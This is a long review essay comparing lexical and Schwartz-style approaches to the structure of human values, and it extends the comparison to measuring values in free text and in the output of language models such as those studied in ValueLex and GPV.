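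The samples in the 2016 comparison varied less in their participants than in their languages, as they were mostly female and highly educated. In the Spanish study, 419 of the 532 participants were women, the average age was 22, nearly half were studying psychology, and more than a third were training to be teachers. The women scored higher than the men on love and happiness and on family, while the men scored higher on social recognition and equilibrium. These differences in how important the values are don't by themselves prove that men's values have a different structure, but 107 men are too few to test this with a list of 566 words.

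A narrow sample can make value structures look more universal than they are, because educated young women in Vienna and Tarragona may resemble each other more than their countries do. It can also hide a factor. If nearly all students think education is important, their ratings of it hardly vary and so can't correlate strongly with anything. Education might then form a clear factor in the wider population but be missing from the student data. A roughly representative sample of 421 people across Austria did answer the Austrian questionnaire, but Renner had already fixed the scales for its 54 items. The survey could therefore test how well those scales worked, but not whether ordinary Austrians would have produced the same factors from the full list of words.

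## Does a structure built from words improve on Schwartz's theory?

De Raad and colleagues presented their 2016 comparison of Dutch, German and Spanish value words partly as an argument against Schwartz's theory. They objected that his list omits values found in ordinary vocabulary, that he applies one fixed framework to every culture, and that no standard outside the theory shows whether the framework is complete. Schwartz rejected most of these charges in a comment in the same journal, *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017). De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues replied to each of his points in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* (2017), paying particular attention to how well the two approaches cover values.

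### Security and beauty

De Raad and colleagues thought Schwartz's list gave too much weight to security and too little to aesthetics. Schwartz replied that the absence of security from their results needs explaining more than its prominence in his theory does. None of the factors or facets in their three-language analysis has security in its name, and the only word that refers to it directly comes 43rd under competence. Yet people who feel even moderately threatened put safety before other concerns, and right-wing politicians often appeal to security.

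Schwartz has the stronger argument here. All three languages have a word for security, as the lexical hypothesis predicts. But a value shows up as a factor only if several words for it correlate, and a language may need very few words for security. Matching the lists through ambiguous English translations probably made the problem worse. The assumption that an important value will have many near-synonyms is weak.

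The complaint about aesthetics is accurate about the survey items. Schwartz's survey had only one relevant item, "a world of beauty", which he counted under universalism. He doubted that one item was too few. Researchers in 20 countries could add missing values to his survey, and none added aesthetics. Among the lexical studies he could find, only the Dutch one had produced a factor partly concerned with it. In the three-language analysis, "aesthetics" fell under the comfort facet of the status factor, which he calls "status and prestige", along with consumption and sexuality. He concluded that the pursuit of beauty does not seem to motivate many people strongly.

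Schwartz's argument from the 20 countries is weak, because the survey already contained "a world of beauty" and a researcher looking for gaps had little reason to add beauty again. The lexical results are better evidence, since they come from his opponents, but they also show that beauty's position among the values is unstable. In Spanish students' ratings, beauty grouped with power and fame, far from universalism, where Schwartz had placed it.

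One possible reason is that "beauty" covers different things. Good looks and elegant possessions can bring status, but a love of landscapes or music has little to do with status, and a respondent who sees only the word "beauty" has to guess which is meant. Separate items for the two would show whether either forms a value of its own. De Raad and colleagues have shown that Schwartz's list includes little about aesthetics, but not that aesthetics is a basic value.

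Asking people to name their own values is a more direct test of coverage. In *Exploring Associations Between the Self-Reported Values, Well-Being, and Health Behaviors*, a study of more than 100,000 web-survey responses from Finland, participants entered 779,392 values in 23,552 wordings, including typing errors. The researchers kept the 723 terms that occurred at least 50 times and tried to sort them into Schwartz's categories. Many had no counterpart among his survey items, so the researchers had to add their own categories.

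It is therefore fair to criticize the survey for incomplete coverage, but Schwartz replied that he never meant his theory to be a catalogue of value terms. According to the theory, any value people name will have a place on the circle, near the values it is compatible with and opposite those it conflicts with. On this reading, a word missing from the survey is not a counterexample unless people rate it as important and it fits nowhere on the circle.

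### Do more words mean more values?

Before sorting the 723 common Finnish terms, one researcher merged the obvious synonyms, such as "buddies" and "good friends", which cut the list by about a third, to 472. Some of the remaining terms, like "friends" and "partner", name people someone cares about and may reflect the same goal.

Schwartz made a similar argument about the dictionary words. Six of the seven factors that De Raad and colleagues extracted from the three languages resembled basic values in Schwartz's theory: power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation. Schwartz also looked at how these factors had split off as more were extracted. The counterparts of self-direction, stimulation and achievement came from a single factor in the four-factor solution, and those of benevolence and tradition came from a single factor in the five-factor solution. Values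 that had shared a factor were also close together on his circle.

The facets followed the same pattern. The facets of interpersonal relatedness mostly corresponded to benevolence and universalism, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. The facets of commitment and tradition corresponded to universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity, which follow one another in that order around the circle.

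Schwartz matched the factors to his values by reading the words after he had seen the results, and such matches are easy to find when a theory is meant to cover every value. They would be more convincing if judges who did not know his circular model had made them. The order in which the factors split is better evidence, because it came from his opponents' calculations.

A list drawn from a dictionary also includes words for personality traits. "Perseverance" and "cheerfulness" can describe what someone is like as well as what they consider important. The instructions are meant to separate the two, since a disorganised person can still rate order as a guiding principle. But people may tend to value what they are good at, and some of the Dutch participants were rating somebody else. The competence factors, on which conscientious people score higher, may therefore partly measure conscientiousness.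 Schwartz's survey has the same problem to a lesser extent, because it includes items such as "helpful" and "ambitious".

Inner balance is a more promising candidate for a missing value than aesthetics. The Austrian nouns gave a factor called balance, and the Spanish words gave one called equilibrium. Borg, Hermann and colleagues reached a similar idea without a dictionary in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS Scales for Personal Values*. They compared one of Schwartz's questionnaires with a scale that sociologists had developed independently, and the sociological scale suggested "peace of mind" as an additional basic value. These three may not be the same value, because the Austrian factors predicted Spanish equilibrium only moderately.

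### The Estonian comparison

In 2002, Aavik and Allik compared ratings of their 78 Estonian words with results from the Schwartz Value Survey. The six Estonian factors correlated only moderately with Schwartz's values, and each factor was related to several of them, so the two sets were only partly interchangeable. They agreed at a more general level, where the Estonian data showed the same two broad dimensions that Schwartz uses to summarise the circle.

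The moderate correlations may mean that the Estonian words captured values that Schwartz's survey lacks, or that both lists cover the same values but divide them in different places. If values form a continuum, a segment marked off by one researcher will usually overlap with several marked off by another, which is the pattern Aavik and Allik found.

Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches*, later examined ratings of the Estonian list with multidimensional scaling, the mapping technique Schwartz uses, and with unfolding. Unfolding places people on the map along with the values, so that each person is close to the values they rate highly. It suits the idea that people look for a compromise between conflicting values. Both methods produced Schwartz's circle from the Estonian words as well as from his own survey, and the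 factors from earlier analyses could be located within it.

This strongly supports Schwartz's theory, because the words came from a dictionary and Aavik had helped choose them for another purpose. It also suggests that much of the disagreement between the two approaches comes from how they analyse ratings.

### Why one method gives factors and another a circle

Multidimensional scaling turns correlations into distances on a map. Bilsky and Janik, in *The structural organization of human values*, describe its ordinal version as a central method for analysing value structure. This version uses only the rank order of the correlations, so the more strongly two words correlate, the closer together they should be.

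Suppose six value words form a perfect circle in this order: freedom, pleasure, wealth, order, obedience, kindness. Neighbours correlate at 0.5, words two steps apart at 0, and opposites at −0.25. These data contain no groups, because every word has the same relation to its neighbours.

An ordinal map reproduces this structure without error, as a regular hexagon with freedom opposite order and wealth opposite kindness. Principal components analysis gives three eigenvalues of 1.75 and three of 0.25, so the eigenvalue rule and the scree test both suggest three factors. Varimax rotation then produces either of the following solutions:

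| Word | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | **0.85** | −0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.23 | **0.85** |
| Pleasure | **0.85** | 0.31 | −0.23 | **0.85** | −0.23 | 0.31 |
| Wealth | 0.31 | **0.85** | −0.23 | **0.85** | 0.31 | −0.23 |
| Order | −0.23 | **0.85** | 0.31 | 0.31 | **0.85** | −0.23 |
| Obedience | −0.23 | 0.31 | **0.85** | −0.23 | **0.85** | 0.31 |
| Kindness | 0.31 | −0.23 | **0.85** | −0.23 | 0.31 | **0.85** |

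Both solutions look like three clear factors, fit the correlations equally well, and score the same on the varimax criterion. But solution A pairs freedom with pleasure, while solution B pairs pleasure with wealth. A researcher who obtained A and another who obtained B would name their factors differently and might conclude that they had found different values. Each factor in A correlates 0.67 with two factors in B and −0.33 with the third. This resembles the Estonian result, although here both solutions come from the same words and ratings.

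Real vocabularies are spread less evenly around the circle. Where a language has many words for one part of the circle, the axes tend to turn towards those words, so two languages with the same circle can produce different factors.

Part of the contrast comes from centring, not from the choice between components and maps. One of the three dimensions in the example is a general factor, on which all six words load equally. Centring removes it and leaves two eigenvalues of 2.47. Plotting the loadings on the two unrotated factors then gives the hexagon again. Principal components analysis can therefore also find a circle if the researcher first removes the general factor and keeps two dimensions.

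Centring also makes the oppositions look stronger. The correlation between freedom and order falls from −0.25 to −0.76, and the correlation between words two steps apart falls from zero to −0.41. *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, by Lee, Soutar and Louviere, proposed best-worst scaling, in which respondents choose the most and least important values from short lists. This records priorities directly, so people cannot rate everything highly, but like centring it discards any real difference in how much people care about values overall.

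A flat map can also make unrelated values look opposed. Four groups of words that are unrelated to each other should all be equally far apart, but four points on a flat surface cannot be. The best compromise is a square, in which each group is about 1.4 times as far from the one diagonally opposite as from its neighbours. A reader might therefore take the diagonal pairs for conflicting values. To rule this out, the researcher has to check how well the distances fit the correlations and whether a third dimension improves the fit.

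The comparison with the sociological scale shows how much the results depend on the method. Borg and colleagues found that the methods usually used for Schwartz's questionnaire gave similar and robust solutions for both questionnaires. The methods usually used for the sociological scale confirmed the predictions with data from Schwartz's questionnaire, but gave unstable solutions with data from the scale they were designed for.

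Schwartz also criticised De Raad and colleagues for using principal components analysis instead of factor analysis. He argued that a component is hard to interpret because it is an index that may combine items measuring different things. The choice of technique probably matters little here, because the two techniques differ only in how they treat the diagonal of the correlation table. With 413 words, the diagonal has 413 entries, compared with 85,078 distinct correlations off it. Schwartz made a stronger point when he observed that the facets of each component also load on the other four. Words arranged in a circle would show this pattern, because each word is related to its neighbours.

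De Raad and colleagues also arranged their Dutch and Spanish values in circles and found a different order from Schwartz's, which is important evidence for their position. Schwartz suggested that differences in items and measurement might explain this, or that values really form a sphere, which would show a somewhat different order from each angle. The sphere makes the theory harder to test, because Schwartz could attribute a wrong order on a flat map to the angle. To keep the theory testable, he would have to say in advance where the values lie on the sphere.

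### One culture's words or one model everywhere

De Raad and colleagues described Schwartz's theory as a fixed framework that cannot capture what is specific to a culture. Schwartz replied that they had confused the theory with decisions about how finely to divide the circle and which items and names to use, all of which researchers can adapt to the people they study.

A Turkish study partly supports this reply. The researchers combined ten of Schwartz's items with 23 goals developed in Turkey, and the ratings of 593 students formed a circle similar to the one found across cultures. But all 23 goals concerned work and achievement, so they tested only a small part of the circle.

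Schwartz's own questionnaires have been tested much more widely. When researchers gave the revised version to 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, the map reproduced the predicted order of all nineteen values. The lexical approach has no comparable test, since its joint analysis covers three European languages and mostly students. However, Schwartz's respondents rated items written to represent his values, so their answers can show that those values are related as expected but cannot reveal a value missing from the questionnaire.

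The circle also fits better in some places than in others. Schwartz and two colleagues had concluded from the European Social Survey that it "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". To measure how much less, Strack and Dobewall analysed 98 samples from 33 countries and divided the variance in the 21 items between the circle's two broad dimensions and acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with everything. The fit was poorer in some clusters of countries than in others. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) calls the circular structure highly robust across cultures but treats the specific correlations between values as a separate matter. Two countries can share the same circular order of values even if the conflicts between values are much sharper in one than in the other.

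The lexical approach starts closer to each culture but loses this advantage when researchers compare cultures. Schwartz pointed out that De Raad and colleagues dropped most of the words unique to one language and so imposed common constructs on respondents, as he does. Their joint analysis also blurred some of the 15 factors found in the separate languages. For five of them, no single common factor accounted for even half of the variance. Schwartz expected the loss to grow as researchers added languages.

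Schwartz has more evidence for a structure that holds across cultures, but De Raad and colleagues are right that his questionnaires are a poor way to discover values he left out. His theory is mainly about which values support each other and which conflict, whereas lexical factors show which groups of value words people in a language community rate alike. A lexical list can still be a hard test of Schwartz's circle of values, because its words were chosen without the circle in mind. The Estonian words passed this test, while the Dutch and Spanish words formed a circle with the values in a different order.

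### Judging a value structure from outside

Schwartz also tried to check five of the lexical factors against an outside standard. He compared how the Netherlands, Austria and Spain ranked on these factors with how they ranked on related cultural dimensions from his own work and that of other researchers. Two of the factors ranked the countries exactly as one of his dimensions did, and he took this as support for those two but not for the other three. This is very weak evidence, both for the two factors and against the other three, because three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so one or two of his eight comparisons would be expected to match perfectly by chance.

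Predicting what people do is a better standard. Schwartz challenged De Raad and colleagues to show that their factors predict and explain more than existing value theories, while still covering what is specific to each culture. He thought these two aims might conflict, because a usable score relies on the few words that best represent a factor and ignores the rest. For example, Renner's Austrian questionnaire has 54 items, while the original lists had 682 words.

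In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) had 271 university students complete measures from seven value models, and compared how well each model predicted helping others, mental health and environmentally friendly behaviour. None of the models came from a lexical study.

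## Can values be read from free text instead of ratings?

An earlier study compared Schwartz's values with categories drawn from language as predictors of behaviour, but took the language from essays rather than a dictionary. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) had 767 people write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The participants also completed Schwartz's survey. The language-model studies depend on using free text instead of ratings, since they analyse what a model writes.

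Software searched the essays for words that tend to occur together and grouped them into 16 value themes and 27 behaviour themes. A person's score on a theme such as "empathy" is the percentage of their words that belong to it. The value themes correlated with 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while Schwartz's values correlated with only six.

Boyd and colleagues counted any correlation of at least 0.1, which is a low bar. Chance would produce only two or three such correlations for the value themes and one or two for Schwartz's values, so it can't explain the gap. But the comparison is biased towards the essays, because people who often use a word in one essay are likely to use it in the other. Some words also belong to both sets of themes. "Child", for example, counts towards the value theme of family growth and the behaviour theme of family care. Survey ratings have no such built-in link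 to the second essay.

A follow-up used the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users and removed the words that the two sets shared. The value themes again had more links to behaviour than Schwartz's values did. However, both sets of scores still came from the same updates, and some of the "behaviours" were topics of conversation, such as severe weather.

One participant's essay shows how fragile these scores can be. Boyd and colleagues thought this person's survey scores revealed little, while the essay scored high for work (4.76%, against an average of 1.10%) and growth (5.95%, against 2.48%). The essay is only 84 words long, so these scores come from four work words and five growth words. Going by the example words listed for each theme, all five growth words are "life" or "live", and one of the four work words is "best" in the phrase "hoping for the best".

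### Counting words from a list

Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, objected that themes drawn from a particular set of texts partly reflect those texts, so each study finds different themes. They instead started from Schwartz's ten values and looked for words that express them. Their candidates were 3,749 words from an existing map of value terms, the 271 words in the value items of Schwartz's questionnaires, and the 20,000 most common words on the web. Experts assigned 2,570 of these to one of the ten values. The researchers then kept the 1,068 words that tended to occur with other words for the same value in at least two of four large collections of text.

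The score for a value is how often its words occur in a text, adjusted for how often the writer uses value words in general. This adjustment serves the same purpose as centring ratings. The method measures how much attention the writer gives a value, not whether the writer is for or against it. Both "safe" and "dangerous" count towards security, on the assumption that people who care about security use both words more.

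Using more words for a value can be a poor sign of holding it. Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared the manifestos of the two main American parties and found more words for openness to change in the Republican ones, although surveys associate the political right with conservation values. They suggested that Republicans use words like "freedom" to defend existing arrangements, such as gun ownership.

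### Do text scores agree with questionnaires?

Ponizovskiy and colleagues checked their dictionary against Schwartz's survey using the essays from *Values in Words* and a set of Facebook updates. In the essays, dictionary scores for seven of the ten values correlated significantly with survey scores for the same values, at 0.12 to 0.31. In the Facebook updates, six did, at 0.10 to 0.16. Power, security and conformity showed no significant correlation in either set. Benevolence words in the essays correlated more strongly with survey scores for conformity than for benevolence, perhaps because people who want to fit in write about kindness.

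The researchers also compared each person's whole ranking of values in the text with their ranking in the survey. The average similarity was 0.41 for the essays and 0.33 for Facebook, but much of that similarity arises because most people rank values in a similar order. When the researchers removed the average ranking, the figures fell to 0.20 and 0.10. In another study, the corresponding figure was 0.66 for ratings by somebody who knew the person well.

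*Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) applied the same dictionary to people's stories. In the first study, 106 psychology students in New Zealand described a positive experience and a great challenge. About 6% of their words were in the dictionary. Achievement ranked second among the values in the stories, while hedonism ranked second in the students' own ratings. Fischer and colleagues recognised that a story about overcoming a challenge is bound to contain achievement words. In a second study, 152 students described seven central memories, writing 2,000 words on average, up from 490, and agreement with the questionnaire improved slightly. In a third, 150 people wrote stories in response to ambiguous material, and their stories no longer agreed with the questionnaire.

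Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, adapted the dictionary to Chinese and tried to account for negation. GPT-4 and a human translator produced 1,938 Chinese words. Chen and Ye used native speakers' ratings to cut these to 1,033, then a synonym dictionary to expand the list to 8,906. Value words counted negatively in sentences with an odd number of negation words, so "I don't think integrity is important" lowered the score for conformity. Even with this correction, agreement with questionnaire scores was no better than in earlier studies. Among 230 people, the correlations ran from −0.11 for security to 0.19 for stimulation.

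| Study | Text | Average correlation with the same value in a questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Ponizovskiy and colleagues | Essays on values and the past week | 0.16 |
| Ponizovskiy and colleagues | Facebook updates | 0.07 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Two life episodes | 0.07 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Seven central memories | 0.12 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Stories about ambiguous material | 0.01 |
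| Chen and Ye | Short passages on principles and desired activities | 0.07 |

Even the highest average correlation, 0.16, means the two measures share less than 3% of their variance. It comes from essays in which people were explicitly told to write about their values.

The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusions. Chen and Ye studied whether people's recent feelings shape their values. When the 230 participants rated their own feelings and values, those who recalled more positive feelings put more weight on openness to change and self-transcendence. Positive feelings were instead associated with self-transcendence and self-enhancement, but not openness to change, when the researchers scored feelings and values from the participants' writing. They then used text scores to study 14,020 social media users before and after the Wuhan lockdown of 2020.

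Low agreement doesn't by itself show that the text scores are wrong, because people may also misreport their values in a questionnaire. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest treating references to values in text as a separate indicator. That is reasonable, but it means a structure computed from text might not match one computed from ratings, even for the same people.

### From counting words to scoring statements

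Word counting misses values that a writer implies but doesn't name, and it doesn't show whose value a word describes. Two newer tools, Kaleido and Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), use language models to read whole statements instead. GPLA uses Kaleido to name the values in models' texts and GPV to score them.

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents Kaleido, a small language model that proposes the values, rights and duties at stake in a situation. It also predicts whether each is relevant and whether it supports or opposes the action. Given "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", it might propose honesty, which opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being, which supports it. The full system generates 100 candidates, discards those it rates as irrelevant, and removes near-duplicates.

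Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, built GPV on the idea that people notice what they value. When a town plans a new park, someone who values pleasure will talk about recreation, and someone who values economic efficiency will talk about the cost. GPV has three steps:

1. A language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in the original study) splits the text into perceptions, which are short statements that each express something about the author's values.
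2. ValueLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 model with further training for this task, estimates how likely it is that each perception is relevant to a given value, and how likely it is to support the value, oppose it, or do either depending on context.
3. The scores for each value are averaged over all the author's perceptions.

If the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the most likely verdict is "support" or "oppose", the score of value v in perception s is

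w = p(support | v, s) − p(oppose | v, s).

Otherwise the perception gives no score for that value.

Suppose a blogger writes, "We argued about the school budget again, and I still think everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." The first step might produce the perception "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities", which Ye and colleagues use as an example of universalism. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

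| Value | Relevant | Support | Oppose | Either | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Power | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tradition | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | none |
| Hedonism | 0.04 | – | – | – | none |

If the blogger later writes that they would hire a relative before a stranger, and this scores −0.51 for universalism, their average for universalism is (0.91 − 0.51)/2 = 0.20.

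This average doesn't depend on how often a writer mentions a value. A blogger who mentions equality once, at 0.91, gets a higher score than one who brings it up in every post at an average of 0.85. Each score also reflects the probability ValueLlama assigns to the statement supporting the value, rather than how much the writer cares, so a mild but clear statement can score higher than a passionate but ambiguous one. GPV therefore measures how consistently and clearly someone endorses a value when it comes up, whereas psychologists define a value by its importance relative to other values.

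### How well does GPV work?

Ye and colleagues tested GPV on 791 blogs and reported that 86.6% of individual scores agreed in direction with the blogger's average. Some of this agreement is expected, because the average is calculated from the same scores and about 80% of all scores were positive.

Ye and colleagues also compared GPV with the Personal Values Dictionary. The correlations were only 0.04 to 0.09 for the four higher-order values. They blame the dictionary for some of the mismatches. In one blog, for instance, it counted "friendly" towards the blogger's values when the word described a classmate. This criticism of word counting is fair, but they didn't compare GPV with the bloggers' own questionnaire answers, so the evidence that GPV measures people's values better is mostly indirect.

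Ye and colleagues had 17 language models answer questions designed to bring out particular values, then scored the answers with GPV. In these scores, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle correlated positively and distant ones negatively. With questionnaires, almost all correlations were positive, which suggests that some models give high ratings to everything. Centring the questionnaire scores did not produce the expected pattern either.

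They then used the value scores to predict which of two models was safer according to a safety benchmark. Predictions from GPV scores were right 85.6% of the time, and those from questionnaire scores 56.7%. But for this test, GPV scored the models' answers to prompts from the benchmark itself. An answer that helps with a dangerous request is direct evidence that a model is less safe, and questionnaire answers contain no such evidence. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPV is better at measuring values in general.

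### What the accuracy figures refer to

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, cite results from the earlier studies to show that language models can do this work. All three annotators marked 91% of Kaleido's outputs as good, and annotators found missing values only 0.35% of the time. ValueLlama matches psychologists' judgements on unfamiliar values with about 90% accuracy.

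Sorensen and colleagues report the 91% for the values, rights and duties that GPT-4 wrote to train Kaleido, not for Kaleido's own outputs. They tested Kaleido by having crowdworkers compare it with GPT-4 on 200 situations, and its three largest versions did better on accuracy and coverage. This is good evidence for Kaleido, but the situations were mostly everyday actions, whereas GPLA applies it to statements taken from text written by language models. The 0.35% is weak evidence that nothing is missing, since it shows only that crowdworkers rarely thought of something to add to a list they were shown.

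The 90% comes from 200 questionnaire items covering 50 values that Ye and colleagues had kept out of the training data. ValueLlama was right about relevance for 90.0% of them and about support or opposition for 91.5%, ahead of both GPT-4 Turbo and Kaleido. The "psychologists' judgements" are the questionnaires' own scoring keys, which list the value each item measures and whether the item supports or opposes it. Since 146 of the 200 items support their value, always answering "support" would be right 73% of the time. Questionnaire items are also unusually easy to score, because psychologists write them to express one value clearly. It is harder to score a paragraph in which a chatbot weighs both sides of a dilemma.

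A smaller test covered the step that splits texts into perceptions. Four graduate students judged 88 perceptions from 20 blog passages, also written by humans, and accepted about 90% as accurate and relevant to the author's values.

### Human values in the training data

ValueLlama was trained on two sources, ValueBench and ValuePrism. ValueBench contains 453 values and about 2,000 items from 44 psychological questionnaires. ValuePrism is the data that Sorensen and colleagues created for Kaleido. They took 31,000 situations from questions people had typed into the demo of an AI system called Delphi, and GPT-4 listed the relevant values, rights and duties for each. Even the instructions for splitting texts into perceptions describe human values as core beliefs "such as Universalism and Tradition", which are two of Schwartz's ten values.

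These tools therefore start from a human vocabulary of values when they read AI text. The vocabulary is broad. ValuePrism alone contains about 4,200 different values, and GPV can score a text for any value a researcher names. This makes the tools much more flexible than a fixed questionnaire. But if a language model consistently favoured something people have no word for, Kaleido would probably label it with the nearest human value or miss it.

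The training also affects the correlations between values, which matter most for a psycholexical study. Ye and colleagues suggest that GPV's results fit Schwartz's circle partly because ValueLlama has learned how values correlate and applies this in its scoring. They present this as an advantage, and it may be one for measuring known values, but it is a serious problem for discovering a structure. If ValueLlama tends to score any statement in favour of kindness as support for equality too, the two values will correlate across language models even if they are unrelated in those models. Scoring the same texts with human judges, or with a tool trained on different data, would help to show how much of the structure comes from the scorer.

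## How did ValueLex draw a value lexicon from language models?

ValueLex was the first attempt to build a value system from language models. In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked the models directly which words describe their values, then looked for groups among the answers. They used neither Kaleido nor GPV. The models included GPT-4, Llama 2 and early versions of Mistral. Developers have since replaced all of these, so the results describe an earlier generation of systems.

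Biedma and colleagues doubted that two frameworks made for people, Schwartz's theory and moral foundations theory, would apply to systems with such different cognition. Moral foundations theory divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In their example, a model answers that sanctity is not important to it, but that accuracy, objectivity and respect are. They also cited evidence that human questionnaires work badly on language models, which tend to agree with statements regardless of content and whose scores change with the wording of the prompt.

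ValueLex started instead from a version of the lexical hypothesis adapted to models, which assumes that a model holds its important values as single words in its "internal parameter space". The researchers reasoned that a model gets its beliefs and preferences only from its training text, where people express values with particular words such as "fairness", "justice" and "efficiency". They also wrote that research on human values does not rely on the lexical hypothesis, which is true of Schwartz's work but overlooks the Estonian study and those that followed. They used the single-word assumption to justify ignoring everything in a model's answer except the value words, but did not test it.

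### From 15 prompts to three dimensions

Biedma and colleagues list 32 models. Seven are pretrained only, which means they have learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Two have had instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of following instructions. The other 23 are "aligned", a label for models whose developers also trained them towards the answers people prefer. The construction had six steps:

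1. The researchers ran the models at various sampling settings and counted each combination of model and setting as a separate respondent, 525 in total.
2. They gave every respondent 15 prompts with similar meanings, several times each. One was "List the words that most accurately represent your value system."
3. They extracted the value words from the answers with matching rules and GPT-4's judgement. This produced 43,884 words, of which 197 were different.
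4. They used factor analysis to find words that tended to appear together in the same responses, and chose the number of dimensions from the eigenvalues.
5. They refined these groups with k-means clustering of embeddings. An embedding represents a word's meaning as a list of numbers, so words with similar meanings have similar numbers. K-means assigns each word to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
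6. GPT-4 suggested a name for each group.

The result was three dimensions with two subdimensions each.

| Dimension | Subdimension | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-competent | Accuracy, improvement, completeness, knowledge |
| Competence | User-oriented | Helpful, factual, cooperativeness, informative |
| Character | Social | Friendliness, empathetic |
| Character | Idealistic | Altruism, patriotism, environmentalism, freedom |
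| Integrity | Professional | Confidentiality, explainability, accessibility |
| Integrity | Ethical | Unbiased, justice |

Some of the divisions between groups look arbitrary. "Accuracy" and "factual" mean almost the same thing for a language model, but one is in the self-competent group and the other in the user-oriented group. Biedma and colleagues publish no eigenvalues, loadings or explained variance, so it is hard to tell how firmly the data support these divisions. They also did not check whether half of the models would give the same groups as the other half.

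The ValueLex researchers saw some resemblance between the models' values and Schwartz's. In their view, competence has elements of achievement and power, character has elements of benevolence and universalism, and integrity resembles conformity, tradition and security. The main difference they reported is that the models' values do not inherently conflict. Achievement and benevolence are in tension in people, but the researchers saw no such tension between competence and character in models, perhaps because models lack personal motives and a social life.

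The method was unlikely to find much conflict. Each model lists the values it holds, so the answers contain only things it endorses. If a word is missing from a list, the model may reject that value, or the list may have had no room for it. In a human study, every respondent rates every word, so researchers can see which values each person rates low.

### What the pretrained models listed

Biedma and colleagues repeated the procedure with only the pretrained models. The 183 respondents produced 11,652 words, 564 of them distinct, including religion, family, money, marriage, leisure and power. The words fell into four groups that resembled Schwartz's four higher-order values.

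This result, probably the most interesting in the study, suggests that models absorb something like the human value vocabulary from their training text, and that later training replaces much of it with the vocabulary of a good assistant. The 197 words in the main list occurred an average of 223 times each, while the 564 words from the pretrained models occurred an average of 21 times each. A larger sample of text normally contains more different words, so sample size can't explain why the main list, which came from the larger sample, has fewer.

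However, a pretrained model responds to a prompt by continuing the text plausibly, not by answering a question about itself. A plausible continuation of "List your values" is a list that some person might have written. One version of LLaMA responded with family, happiness, work, money, health, faith, religion, friends and, oddly, "cherish". Such a list shows what people write about their values rather than what the model treats as important. The resemblance to Schwartz's theory is also partly due to the naming step, because GPT-4's training data very likely included his theory and GPT-4 could have used his labels.

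### Scoring unfinished sentences

The second stage measured how strongly each model leaned towards the six subdimensions. Biedma and colleagues used a projective test rather than a questionnaire. In a projective test, the respondent reacts to something ambiguous and so may reveal attitudes that a direct question would miss. They adapted the 40 sentence beginnings of the Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank, a psychological test from 1950, into a set of 50, including "I regret...", "My greatest fear..." and "Other LLMs...". This format also suits pretrained models, which can complete a sentence but can't reliably answer a question.

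GPT-4 scored each completion for each value on a scale from 0 to 6. A score of 6 means that the completion agrees with the value, 3 is neutral, and 0 means that it conflicts with the value. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them:

wᵢ = (1 / (|S| · |Θ| · M)) · Σ φ(y, vᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the model's score for value vᵢ, |S| is the number of sentence beginnings, |Θ| is the number of sampling settings, M is the number of completions for each combination of beginning and setting, and φ is the rescaled score that GPT-4 gives to completion y. The sum runs over all the completions. If a model wrote only four completions and they scored 6, 3, 3 and 5 for a value, wᵢ would be 17/24, or about 0.71.

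To check GPT-4's scoring, the researchers scored a small set of completions by hand and found a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.8 between their scores and GPT-4's. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, and the quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. A kappa of 0.8 is good agreement and shows that GPT-4 applied the scale much as the researchers did, but the check didn't test whether sentence completions reveal a model's values.

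Several of the sentence beginnings are also less ambiguous than a projective test needs. "Being transparent...", "Feeling empathy..." and "Patriotism is..." each name a value that the models had listed, so a model that completes one of them is answering a fairly direct question about that value.

Averages near the middle of the scale are hard to interpret. If five of a model's 50 completions express a value as strongly as possible and the other 45 are unrelated to it, the average is 0.55, barely above the neutral 0.5. A model that weakly expresses the value in every completion could get the same score.

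### Size and training

All the models scored high on competence, especially its self-competent half. Mistral and Tulu 2 put more weight on competence, while Baichuan put more on integrity. GPT-4 scored lower on character than on the other two dimensions, and the LLaMA models scored consistently low on character.

The pretrained models scored neutral, the instruction-tuned models slightly higher on all six subdimensions, and the aligned models higher still. Part of this difference may come from how well the models handle the task. When one pretrained Llama 2 model had to complete a sentence beginning with "I", it produced a question about upgrading computer memory. Text like this has no bearing on empathy or justice, so a neutral score for it means there was nothing to measure. Comparing the instruction-tuned and aligned models is more informative because both usually write a relevant sentence,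 but the comparison includes only two instruction-tuned models.

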